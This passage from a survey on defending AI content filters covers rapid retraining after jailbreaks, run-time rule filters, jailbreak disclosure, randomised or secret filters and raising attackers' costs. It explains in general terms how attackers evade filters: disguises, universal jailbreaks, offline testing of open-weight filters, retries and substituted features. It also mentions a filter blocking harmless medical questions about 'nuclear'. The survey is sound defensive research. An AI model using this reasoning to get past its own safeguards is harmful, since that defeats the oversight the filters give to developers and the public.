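where n is the number of attacks that have used the edge and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose β is ½ and there are two known edges, both with w = 1. Attackers have used the first three times and the second once. The weights are 8 and 2, so the first edge gets 80% of the budget. If the next attack uses the second edge, the weights become 8 and 4, and the first edge's share falls to 67%. With β close to 0 the defender would overreact to a single attack, and with β close to 1 it would hardly react at all. Barth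 and colleagues start with a low β and raise it as attacks accumulate.

They prove that after T attacks, the attacker's average profit exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against the best fixed division of the budget by at most

B · √(ln E / 2T) + B · (ln E + m) / T

where E is the number of edges and m is the average of 1/w. With ten edges and w = 1 throughout, the limit is 14% of B after 100 attacks and about 1% after 10,000. The fixed plan in this comparison can be one that somebody drew up knowing the whole network and every attack to come. An attacker who actually faced that plan could also have chosen attacks that suited it better, so the comparison is generous to the planner.

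A defender who reacts to attacks can do better than one who plans with poor information. Suppose only one of ten equally exposed targets is valuable and the defender doesn't know which. A planner has to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return on spending is ten times higher than it would be against a defender who knew. The reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

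For a content filter, the edges would correspond roughly to kinds of disguise, and the budget to training examples and staff time. The result depends on conditions that a filter may not meet. The defender must see every attack and be able to move its budget without loss, but a filter retrained only on the latest attacks may forget older ones. The proof also covers only an average over many rounds, so it applies only if no single attack is catastrophic. The benchmark is a fixed plan or, in an extension, a plan that changes a set number of times, so a planner who kept revising might do better.

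### Turning one example into a thousand

Filters often do badly on attacks that were missing from their training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. Against three unfamiliar kinds of disguise, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. The developer can add the new attacks to the training data, but may have only one or two examples of each in the first hours.

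*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) addressed this shortage by using a language model to generate more examples. The team took six attack strategies and assumed that the developer had seen one successful attack of each kind. For each strategy, the language model described how the example worked and then made 1,000 attempts to write similar attacks with other harmful goals. The team fine-tuned a request filter, Llama Guard 2, on the results and on harmless queries. They then set its threshold so that it refused about as many queries as before.

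Averaged over three AI models of the time, including GPT-4o, the update cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants of those strategies, which the filter had not seen, by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit came from generating many training examples from each observed attack. When the team instead repeated the single observed example in the training data, attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set of generated examples. Another method, which needs less computation, had a language model write text patterns for the filter to block. It also worked well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness dropped more on the variants.

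Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, probably in part because the training data included harmless queries from the same collection as the test. The unseen variants are also a limited test of adaptation, because the team wrote them without reference to the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

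### Retraining a filter in service

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later tested filters over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, ordered by date. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector every week, with its own classifications of the new queries as labels, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with one false positive per 1,000 harmless queries. This worked as well as having people label every query.

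Training a detector on its own labels works only while new attacks resemble old ones. If the detector misses a completely new attack, it labels that attack harmless and then trains on the mistake. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't design attacks to get around it, so it measures how well retraining keeps up with changes in which jailbreaks are popular. It would be harder to keep up with an attacker who studies each new version of the detector.

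*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of retraining in a commercial product. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used the system it describes since April 2026 to update a filter with 1.7 billion parameters. When staff confirm a new threat, they describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, the harmless examples use it too, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. If the threat is a new topic, the harmless examples are legitimate questions about that topic.

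The system then has the current filter judge the new examples, and keeps all those the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This matters because a filter can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. The original filter caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling, and it blocked 67% of harmless requests that used one new disguise. After training on 2,740 of the 4,000 gambling examples, the filter caught 99% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones.

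To stop the filter from forgetting, the system trains each version from the same base model on everything kept from earlier rounds. Ming and colleagues give F1 scores for six threats, in the order in which the filter learned them:

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own round | Just after | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
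| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The last column suggests that forgetting need not be a serious problem, at least over six rounds. Scores on general safety benchmarks also held up. But earlier rounds did little to prepare the filter for the next threat, as the second column shows. After five rounds of retraining, the filter scored only 68.7 on the third disguise, so that disguise would often have worked until somebody noticed it.

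A round of retraining takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs an extra stage of training, and about two of those hours are human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, failing only on an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly. Some of the authors work at Sangfor, so these are the company's own figures. The test examples for the six threats came mostly from its own traffic, though the filter also scored between 92 and 97 on reproductions of three published attacks. No test involved an attacker who had tried the retrained filter and was looking for a way past it.

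### Filters that take new rules without retraining

Sixteen hours is still much longer than it takes to type a new instruction. Some recent filters take their rules as input at run time, along with the content to be checked, so an operator can change what they block without changing their parameters.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter from the French company Mistral, with 3 billion parameters. The operator writes a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the filter compares the scores z that the model gives to the two possible answers:

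s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If s is above 0.5, the content counts as a violation. To make the filter's output depend on the question, Mistral trained it on pairs of examples that have the same text but closely related questions, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a written policy and reason about it before giving a verdict. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested them on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that only reads the policy. The reasoning also takes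 a lot of compute, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model examines.

Mistral's adaptability test measures how well a filter applies rules it was not trained on. Calvi and colleagues defined 52 narrow categories of harm, separate from those used in training, and had language models write pairs of texts. One text in each pair broke the rule being tested and the other broke a neighbouring rule, so a filter that flagged all harmful content would misclassify one text in each pair. Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3%. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% but needs far more computation to classify each text.

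These scores do not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The language models wrote the test texts to fit particular categories, and nobody rewrote them after seeing which ones a filter caught. The adaptability test also has no category for jailbreaks. Calvi and colleagues leave those to other benchmarks, which are also fixed collections. OpenAI tested its models against known jailbreaks, but only as chatbots, which is not their intended use.

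A new rule is most useful when the harm is new and the wording is ordinary, as with Sangfor's gambling problem, which an operator could have described in one sentence. A new rule is less useful against a new disguise, because the existing rule already forbids the underlying request and the filter fails to recognise it. Restating the rule may not help, and a rule against the style of the disguise would also block harmless texts written in that style.

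Operators can also reduce false positives by writing run-time rules for their own users. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* mentions a medical physicist who called Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". A hospital could write its own question for the filter that allows for medical uses of the word.

### What a day of delay costs

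The value of a quick response depends on how much harm attackers can do in the meantime. For a single new disguise, a rough estimate is

expected harm = successful attacks per day × harm per success × days until the filter blocks it

Suppose fraudsters use a disguise successfully 10 times a day and each success costs somebody $200. If the developer takes 90 hours (3.75 days) to update the filter, the expected harm is $7,500. If the update takes 16 hours, the expected harm is about $1,330, or 82% less.

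But the harm begins with the first successful attack, and Sangfor's 16 hours are counted only from when staff confirm the threat. If confirmation takes another ten days, the totals become $27,500 and about $21,330, and faster retraining saves only 22%. The developer would then gain much more by noticing attacks sooner than by retraining even faster.

Retraining quickly also makes attacks less profitable. Suppose a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find, like the one against Anthropic's exchange classifier. An attacker who can use it 10 times a day for nearly 11 days spends about an hour of search on each use. If the developer notices and blocks it within 16 hours, the attacker gets fewer than seven uses and has spent about 15 hours on each. Many fraudsters would decide that this isn't worth their time, but someone who needs only one answer would not be put off.

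For that attacker the formula is too optimistic. If the developer learns of a disguise only through its first successful use, the expected harm is

harm per success × (1 + further successes per day × days until the filter blocks it)

For fraud, the extra term adds $200. If one successful attack could do a billion dollars of harm, the total is at least a billion dollars, however fast the developer responds. Barth and colleagues exclude such cases from their result, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

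Retraining quickly can still sometimes help with serious threats. A dangerous project may need a long series of answers, which gives the developer time to interrupt it. Attackers may also try a jailbreak on milder requests first. In the best case, a researcher finds the jailbreak first and reports it before anyone has used it to do harm.

### Noticing, labelling and reporting

A filter classifies the attacks it misses as harmless, so developers need another way to find them. Piet and colleagues tested a method that separates a suspected disguise from the request inside it, combines the disguise with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the AI model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the detector that retrained itself. But the method found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed, so it may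 be more useful for alerting staff than for blocking.

Another option is to update the filter when inputs differ from the training data, as *AdaptiveGuard* does. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, because the texts looked ordinary. Ming and colleagues' own system looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, but in practice Sangfor learns of new harmful topics mainly from its customers. Staff then confirm each threat before retraining begins, which takes time but makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the filter with misleading examples.

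Outside researchers find many jailbreaks too, and they often have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. Both companies accept reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes. Researchers have to be admitted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity rating based on criteria they can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

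Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for the strategies they tested, though Google could fairly reply that blocking known strategies leaves the underlying weakness in place. Either way, the buttons are a poor substitute, because they don't let researchers describe a method or assure them that anyone will act on it.

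Barton-Cooper is a researcher who has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave heads an organisation that tests models for developers, so both have a stake in the matter. But the secrecy they complain about could slow rapid response. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who has reported it to one company to warn the others. The others might then each have to discover the attack themselves, which would delay their responses.

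Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly forced the model's suspension over its cyber capabilities. Its programme for reporting jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction remains closed, although early warning matters most where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. One reason for caution is that a jailbreak published before the fix would be available to the people the filter is meant to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a temporary embargo instead of permanent silence. Under their proposal, an independent organisation would pass each report to every affected developer and publish how long the fixes took.

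## The case for secret or randomised filters

A filter stays the same between retrainings, so an attacker who knows it can calculate which disguise will pass. The defender can disrupt this calculation by hiding the filter, so that the attacker has to guess how it works. Alternatively, the defender can publish the filter but randomise part of each decision, so that even someone who has read the full specification cannot predict the result.

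A secret filter protects only until somebody learns its fixed rule. A randomised filter has no fixed rule to leak, but an attacker can get past it by luck and can try again if he fails.

### Two filters and a coin

Suppose harmful content comes in two disguises, a and b. Filter 1 blocks only disguise a, and filter 2 blocks only disguise b. An attacker who knows which filter is in use picks the other disguise and always gets through. If the defender instead chooses between the filters by a fair coin toss for each request, each disguise passes half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin.

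The defender's coin has to be fair. If the defender uses filter 1 with probability q, disguise a passes with probability 1 − q and disguise b with probability q. The attacker chooses the disguise that is more likely to pass, so the defender does best at q = ½. The attacker has to randomise too, because if he always used disguise a, the defender would always use filter 1. When both choose each of their options with probability ½, the result is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

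Retries weaken the protection considerably. If they carry no penalty and the defender tosses the coin again for each try, the attacker has a 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%, chance of passing within three tries. Tossing the coin only once per account would be worse, because an attacker whose first disguise fails then knows which filter he faces, and his second disguise is certain to pass.

Randomness therefore deters an attacker only if a blocked attempt costs him something, such as his account. Let G be what he gains by passing, c the cost of a blocked attempt and s the chance that an attempt passes. If he keeps trying until he succeeds, he can expect (1 − s)/s blocked attempts on the way, so he stays away only if

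c > G · s / (1 − s)

If a fair coin toss chooses between two filters, the attacker's chance of success, s, is ½, and deterring him requires that he lose more from a blocked attempt than the answer is worth to him, G. If only one attempt in 100 passed, a loss of just over 1% of G would be enough. Where a single success could be catastrophic, the attacker may value it so highly that no ban would deter him.

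The defender should run both filters on every request, which blocks both disguises, unless doing so would take too much computation or block too many harmless requests. In those cases, choosing one filter by coin flip is useful. If each filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, and never the same ones, running both blocks two in 1,000, while the coin flip still blocks one. The filters must also have different weaknesses. If a third disguise gets past both, the attacker will use it and the coin flip will make no difference.

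A cascade could use chance in a similar way. Suppose the defender sends a random 1% of exchanges to the second stage, which uses more compute, regardless of their first-stage score, and the second stage detects a disguise that fools the first. It will catch a single disguised request only 1% of the time, but if an attacker needs 100 answers, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of the requests.

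### Randomising over thresholds

Real defenders can choose from more than two classifiers. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, started from every possible classifier and worked out which ones a defender should choose among at random. By their account, Vorobeychik and Li's *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (2014) had compared two classifiers and asked when the defender should always use one and when it should choose between them with equal probability.

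In the 2017 model, the sender is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses an item v, which brings him a reward R(v), and he loses c_d if the classifier flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for false alarms:

Attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d · [1 if the classifier flags v, otherwise 0]

Defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · (share of ordinary items that the classifier flags)

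In most cases no pair of fixed choices by the defender and the attacker is an equilibrium. If the defender always used the same classifier, the attacker would send the most rewarding item that the classifier doesn't flag, and the defender would then want to flag that item.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that a defender who picks classifiers at random does no worse by picking only from threshold classifiers, which flag every item whose reward to an attacker is at or above a set level. The defender's strategy affects both sides' payoffs only through the probability that each item is flagged. At equilibrium this probability never falls as the reward rises, and a random threshold can produce any such pattern. With ten possible items, the defender has to consider 11 classifiers instead of 1,024.

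If the possible rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, the equilibrium has this form:

Probability that the threshold is rᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d

Probability that the attacker chooses reward rᵢ = ((1 − p)/p) · (c_fa/c_d) · (share of ordinary items with reward rᵢ)

Both formulas apply from some minimum reward upwards, with adjustments at the two ends of the range. Each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between options. In a numerical example in the paper, rewards rise in steps of 1 and the attacker loses 120 if detected, so each threshold inside the range has probability 1/120. One more unit of reward raises the chance of detection by 1/120, so the attacker loses 1 more on average, which cancels the gain. The attacker copies the pattern of ordinary use among the most rewarding items, so if the defender flags any of these items, it loses as much from false alarms as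 it gains from detections.

The defender can publish these probabilities. Its equilibrium mix also gives it the best worst-case average payoff, so whatever the attacker does, the defender averages at least its equilibrium payoff.

The model fits some AI filters better than others because it assumes that attackers keep their reward even when the classifier flags them. Dritsoula and colleagues say that this assumption suits fake news and malicious apps, which earn money until somebody removes them, but not a spam filter that blocks a message before delivery. The model fits Claude's assessments of conversations after it has replied fairly well, but a filter that stops the answer is more like the spam filter.

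To adapt the attacker's half of the calculation, suppose he can always get an answer worth K but wants one worth R, and a ban lowers his payoff by c_d. To deter him, the defender must catch the more valuable request with probability (R − K)/c_d if he keeps the answer, but only (R − K)/(R + c_d) if he loses it. With K = 2, R = 10 and c_d = 10, these probabilities are 80% and 40%. Blocking the answer in time therefore halves the required detection rate in this example, again assuming that he has only one attempt.

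### Why a fixed filter can always be improved

Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes, have reached a similar conclusion. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who incurs a small penalty for either the share of inputs altered or the average size of the changes. They prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, one in which neither side randomises. The attacker alters only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. The best classifier against that attack classifies inputs near the boundary differently, and a different attack then works best.

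They propose training a second classifier on the attacks that beat the first, then choosing between the two at random, using the first more often. With suitable probabilities, this always lowers the worst-case loss. In one illustration, an attacker can get 8 points misclassified. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, which leaves 7. Choosing between two classifiers with equal probability makes 6 of the original attacks fail half the time and adds 3 new ones that work half the time, for an average of 6.5.

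Pinot and colleagues tested a randomised mix of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Under an attack designed for the mix, it classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier with adversarial training. On unaltered images it scored 80%, slightly below the single classifier's 83%. These results are from 2020, and the team offers no guarantee against better attacks. They also point out that several earlier defences, which combined classifiers by vote, had failed against adaptive attackers. A vote among fixed classifiers always produces the same result on the same input, so it adds no uncertainty for the attacker.

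Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomise as well. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, the game always has an approximate equilibrium, in which the lowest error the defender can guarantee is arbitrarily close to the highest error the attacker can guarantee. Their opening example resembles the one with two filters. Under attack, each of two fixed classifiers is always wrong, while choosing between them by coin toss gives the wrong answer 75% of the time, which is better but still very bad.

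*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) computes a good mix of defences by reducing the game to a table of known defences and attacks, which linear programming solves quickly. The solution accounts only for the attacks in the table. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) gives conditions for a unique equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but also identifies cases in which the attacker's best response is always to attack.

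### Who sees the draw

The benefit of randomness also depends on whether the attacker learns which filter was drawn before he chooses his disguise. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, assume that people know the probabilities but not the result, and that the defender draws a new classifier for every decision. The best randomised classifier is then at least as good as the best fixed one, because the defender can put all the probability on a single classifier.

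They also give two conditions under which it should be strictly better: even the best fixed classifier makes some mistakes once people have adapted to it, and at least two equally good classifiers call for different adaptations. The second condition is plausible when the data contain redundant information, because two good classifiers can then rely on different features.

Suppose two filters measure different features, removing either feature costs an attacker 1.5, and passing is worth 2 to him. If he knew which filter he faced, he would remove the feature it measures. If a coin toss decides the filter, removing one feature brings him 1 on average at a cost of 1.5, and removing both brings him 2 at a cost of 3. He therefore gives up, unless he can resubmit the same altered content for free until it passes.

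But the same arithmetic applies to a loan applicant who deserves a loan and has to change something to qualify. He gives up too, and the lender wrongly turns him down. Geary and Gouk assume in their proof that a classifier makes fewer mistakes when people have adapted to a different one. This is reasonable when only attackers adapt, as is roughly the case with content filters, but it isn't true in general.

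Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, appear to disagree about hiding the draw. Their defender faces T people one after another and tries to keep its regret low, meaning the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier in hindsight. Citing earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues, they write that if the defender hides the draw, its regret may grow in proportion to T. If it reveals the draw before each person responds, their own method's expected regret grows only with √(T log n), where n is the number of candidate classifiers.

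A content filter should not reveal the result of its random draw. In the example with two filters, an attacker who saw the draw would use the other disguise and always pass. The defender's regret would still be zero, because either filter used permanently would also let every attack through. In Hutton and colleagues' model, randomisation protects the defender against an opponent who knows only the probabilities when deciding which person to send next, but not against the person who then adapts.

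One of Hutton and colleagues' methods, for cases in which some classifier makes no mistakes, has another drawback. The defender occasionally accepts everyone in order to see their real features, since people who are sure of acceptance have no reason to disguise themselves. With 1,000 candidate classifiers and 10,000 people, this would happen about 2.6% of the time. Some lenders might tolerate that, but a developer guarding against weapons could not. Hutton and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough sequence, randomised methods face the same lower limit on mistakes as deterministic ones.

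### Secrecy and open design

Cryptographers try to build systems that stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about them except a key. They follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, because a design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace, while a key is easy to replace. A randomised filter follows the principle, since its only secret is a random draw that the defender has not yet made. A hidden filter follows it less well, because although its trained parameters are a little like a key and can be replaced by retraining, each verdict reveals something about them.

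*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a warning from Hardt and colleagues' original paper on strategic classification that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Information may leak, and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers collected people's data to reconstruct the credit-scoring company SCHUFA's secret formula.

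Secrecy can still be worth having if it slows the attacker down. In Pinot and colleagues' game, an attack that has to work against an unknown classifier is always less effective than one designed for a known classifier. An attacker who has to experiment also sends failed attempts, and the developer can log these and may close his account. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter succeeded in large part because the spammer didn't know about it.

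Dritsoula and colleagues simulated how much a defender gains from a secret feature. Their attacker tries to break into a valuable server while scanning the network for other targets. At first the defender counts only visits to the server, and the attacker knows this. The defender's payoff rises when it secretly starts to measure how many of a user's connections fail, then drops when the attacker finds out and adapts. Once both sides have adjusted, the defender is still better off than with one feature but has lost most of the gain. The researchers warn that the period of secrecy may be too short to justify collecting the extra data.

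Hiding the defender's costs may achieve even less. In another of their simulations, the attacker's best strategy stayed the same over wide ranges of the false-alarm cost, so he needed only a rough guess of that cost.

### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also hurt the defender directly. Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as a classifier's error rate when people have to guess its rule, minus its error rate when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, the defender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

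Their simplest simulation shows how this can happen. Applicants' scores follow a standard bell curve centred on 0, and everyone with a score of 0 or more deserves a loan. A loan is worth 2 and raising the score by 1 costs 1, so applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 2 to get one. A bank that expects this sets the bar at 2. If applicants know where the bar is, only the deserving ones reach it and the bank makes no mistakes.

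Now suppose the bank hides the bar, which is at 2, and applicants think it is at 1.95. Deserving applicants who raise their scores stop at 1.95, and those already between 1.95 and 2 leave theirs unchanged. The bank wrongly rejects all of them, 48% of all applicants, even though only 0.3% of applicants have original scores between 1.95 and 2. Guessing too high does much less damage, because if applicants think the bar is at 2.05, only the 2% with scores just above 0 give up.

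In the simulation, applicants estimated the bar from examples of earlier decisions. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples, and it levelled off at about 30 points with around 100. On real data from 20,222 loans, it fell from about 9 points to about 4 when applicants had 4,096 examples each. The paper also proves that the price must be positive if the share of people whose outcome changes when the rule is hidden is more than twice the classifier's error rate when the rule is public. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that publishing a classifier can reduce its errors. The price of opacity can also be negative, as it was in a simulation with two overlapping groups of applicants.

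For content filters, the most important assumption in the case for publishing is that people who deserve to pass also have to adapt. Ghalme and colleagues prove that anyone whose outcome changes under secrecy would have passed the public rule but fails the hidden one. In the loan example, many of these people are deserving applicants. If only attackers adapt, secrecy changes outcomes only by stopping attacks, so the price of opacity cannot be positive. Since most people with harmless requests don't adapt, the case for publishing is much weaker for AI companies than for banks.

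Secrecy also hinders legitimate users who try to adapt to the filter. A biologist whose question the filter refuses may reword it several times without knowing what caused the refusal. A developer can help her by explaining which kinds of request the filter allows, without releasing the trained parameters. Attackers will read the explanation too, but they will learn much less from it than they would from the parameters about which wording will pass. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* studies this kind of partial disclosure. As Geary and Gouk describe it, people in that model hold beliefs about which classifier is in use, and the defender decides how much to tell them.

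Developers who release a filter with open weights, as Mistral did with Shieldstral, give up most of these options. Anyone can download the filter and test disguises on their own computer, where attempts cost almost nothing and nobody can ban them. An operator can still hide the filter's threshold or the rule they wrote for it. They can also choose at random among several open filters, but an attacker can download them all and search for a disguise that passes every one. The random choice then protects the operator only if no such disguise is worth the money or effort to the attacker.

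## The case for making evasion expensive

Randomising does little against an attacker who can find one disguise that passes every filter at a price he is willing to pay. Another view is that the defender should concentrate on that price. It doesn't need to make evasion impossible, only to make it cost more than it brings in. Suppose that finding a disguise costs the attacker S, that he uses it n times, and that each use costs him W in effort and lost usefulness. If each success is worth G to him, evasion pays only while

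S/n + W < G

The defender can raise W by measuring features that the attacker can't change without spoiling the content, and can raise S by leaving fewer weaknesses to find. Both usually require more measurement, which the defender must do on every exchange, including the harmless ones. On this view, a good filter adds a lot to the attacker's costs and little to the defender's.

### Features that last

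Developers normally choose the features that best separate harmful from harmless content in past data. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, proposed choosing the ones that separate best after both sides have adapted. In their game, the defender decides which features to measure, the attacker transforms his content, and the defender then retunes the filter. The attacker therefore commits first, unlike in Brückner and Scheffer's version. A disguised item that passes earns him

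max(k − a · |change|, 0)

where k is the profit from undisguised content and a is the cost of each unit of change. At equilibrium, he chooses the transformation that leaves him the highest average profit against the retuned filter.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues simulated five features and estimated the filter's error rate for every combination of them. These are some of the results:

| Features measured | Error before the attacker adapts | Estimated error at equilibrium |
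|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| 2 and 5 | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| All five | 0.6% | 6.1% |

Feature 5 is the best single feature before the attacker adapts and the worst at equilibrium, even though each unit of change costs him five times as much as for feature 1. Harmful items all have feature 5 values close to 3.5, while harmless items average 5.5. The attacker can multiply his values by 1.5, which moves them to around 5.25, in the middle of the harmless range. This costs him about 18% of his profit, and almost everything he sends gets through. The harmful values of feature 1 are so spread out that multiplying them hides hardly any more items. The cost per unit of change is therefore a poor guide, and the defender has to compare the cost of the whole disguise with what the attacker earns.

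Raising the cost of evasion slightly may achieve nothing. In simulations with a single feature, the attacker kept disguising his content until the cost of changing it passed a threshold, and increases beyond a certain level made little difference.

Another simulation used 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email. The attacker can always make each feature as common in his content as in harmless content, and then no weighting of the features helps, so only the cost of changing them can stop him. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared all 2,300 sets of three features. The best sets, which consisted of features that were expensive to change, had an estimated equilibrium error of about 5%. The worst had an estimated error of about 50%, though they had also separated the two classes well until the attacker adapted.

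Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the method to 5,850 loan applications from an online lender. Their filter separated good from bad applications with 90% accuracy, but if applicants could lie for free, accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. If improving any of five attributes by one level cost $500, accuracy was 72%, and it hardly changed at $300, $400 or $600. Using only half of the attributes still gave 71%. But the researchers had created many of the bad applications themselves, by worsening the credit scores and incomes in applications that the lender had removed, so the 90% partly reflects their own alterations.

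The lending case also shows that a defender can change the costs. Falsely claiming to own a home cost applicants nothing because the lender never checked. A lender that asks for proof makes the same lie expensive without changing its classifier.

### Substitutes

The loan results suggest that a defender can save money by measuring fewer features. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), showed how this can go wrong. Earlier models had priced a disguise by its distance from the content the attacker would ideally send:

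cost = Σ aᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here aᵢ is how much feature i matters to the attacker. When a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", the formula counts two changes, removing one word and adding another, though the message loses almost nothing. Li and Vorobeychik instead grouped features that can stand in for each other and counted only the smallest change within each group. Evasion became easier as the groups grew larger.

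In the three-feature filter from earlier, removing features A and B costs the attacker 11, of which A accounts for 8, and his gain is 12. Suppose he can instead replace A with a fourth feature, D, which serves him nearly as well, for 2. If the filter doesn't measure D, replacing A and removing B brings the score to 0 at a cost of 5. If the filter measures D and gives it the same weight as A, the replacement doesn't lower the score, and his cost goes back to 11. Measuring D more than doubles the cost of evasion, even if D is so rare in past data that it seems useless.

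Li and Vorobeychik tested this with four types of classifier on two collections of email and one of online advertisements. Accuracy without an attacker stopped improving after a certain number of features, but the best number tended to be higher when there was an attacker. Their simplest remedy was to merge each group of substitutes into one feature that records whether any of them is present. This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's method on one of the email collections but did relatively badly on the other.

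Their more general remedy is a Stackelberg game in which the defender chooses the filter's weights w to

minimise α · Σ ℓ(−w·x) over harmless x + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(w·F(x, w)) over harmful x + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

The loss ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) penalises wrong verdicts and correct ones with too small a margin, and α sets the importance of false positives relative to false negatives. F(x, w) is the disguise the attacker finds for x against this filter, or x itself if no disguise fits his budget. The last term pushes weights to zero, so by itself it would make the filter drop as many features as possible. The middle term counteracts this, since each dropped feature may give the attacker a free substitute.

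Accounting for the attacker's response makes this a large integer program. Li and Vorobeychik made it manageable by grouping the harmful examples into 100 typical attackers and adding possible disguises only when an attacker needed them. The resulting filter beat an ordinary classifier and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's method in every comparison. The filter used more features when the attacker could send more queries. But the main comparisons allowed the attacker only 5 or 10 queries, while people testing AI filters have sent hundreds of thousands.

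Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, replaced the integer program with a form of adversarial training because the program could handle only dozens of features. In each round, the defender adds the attacker's best disguise for every harmful example to the training data. The process stops when no new disguises appear, which took 5 to 20 rounds. The method works with any type of classifier and handled thousands of features.

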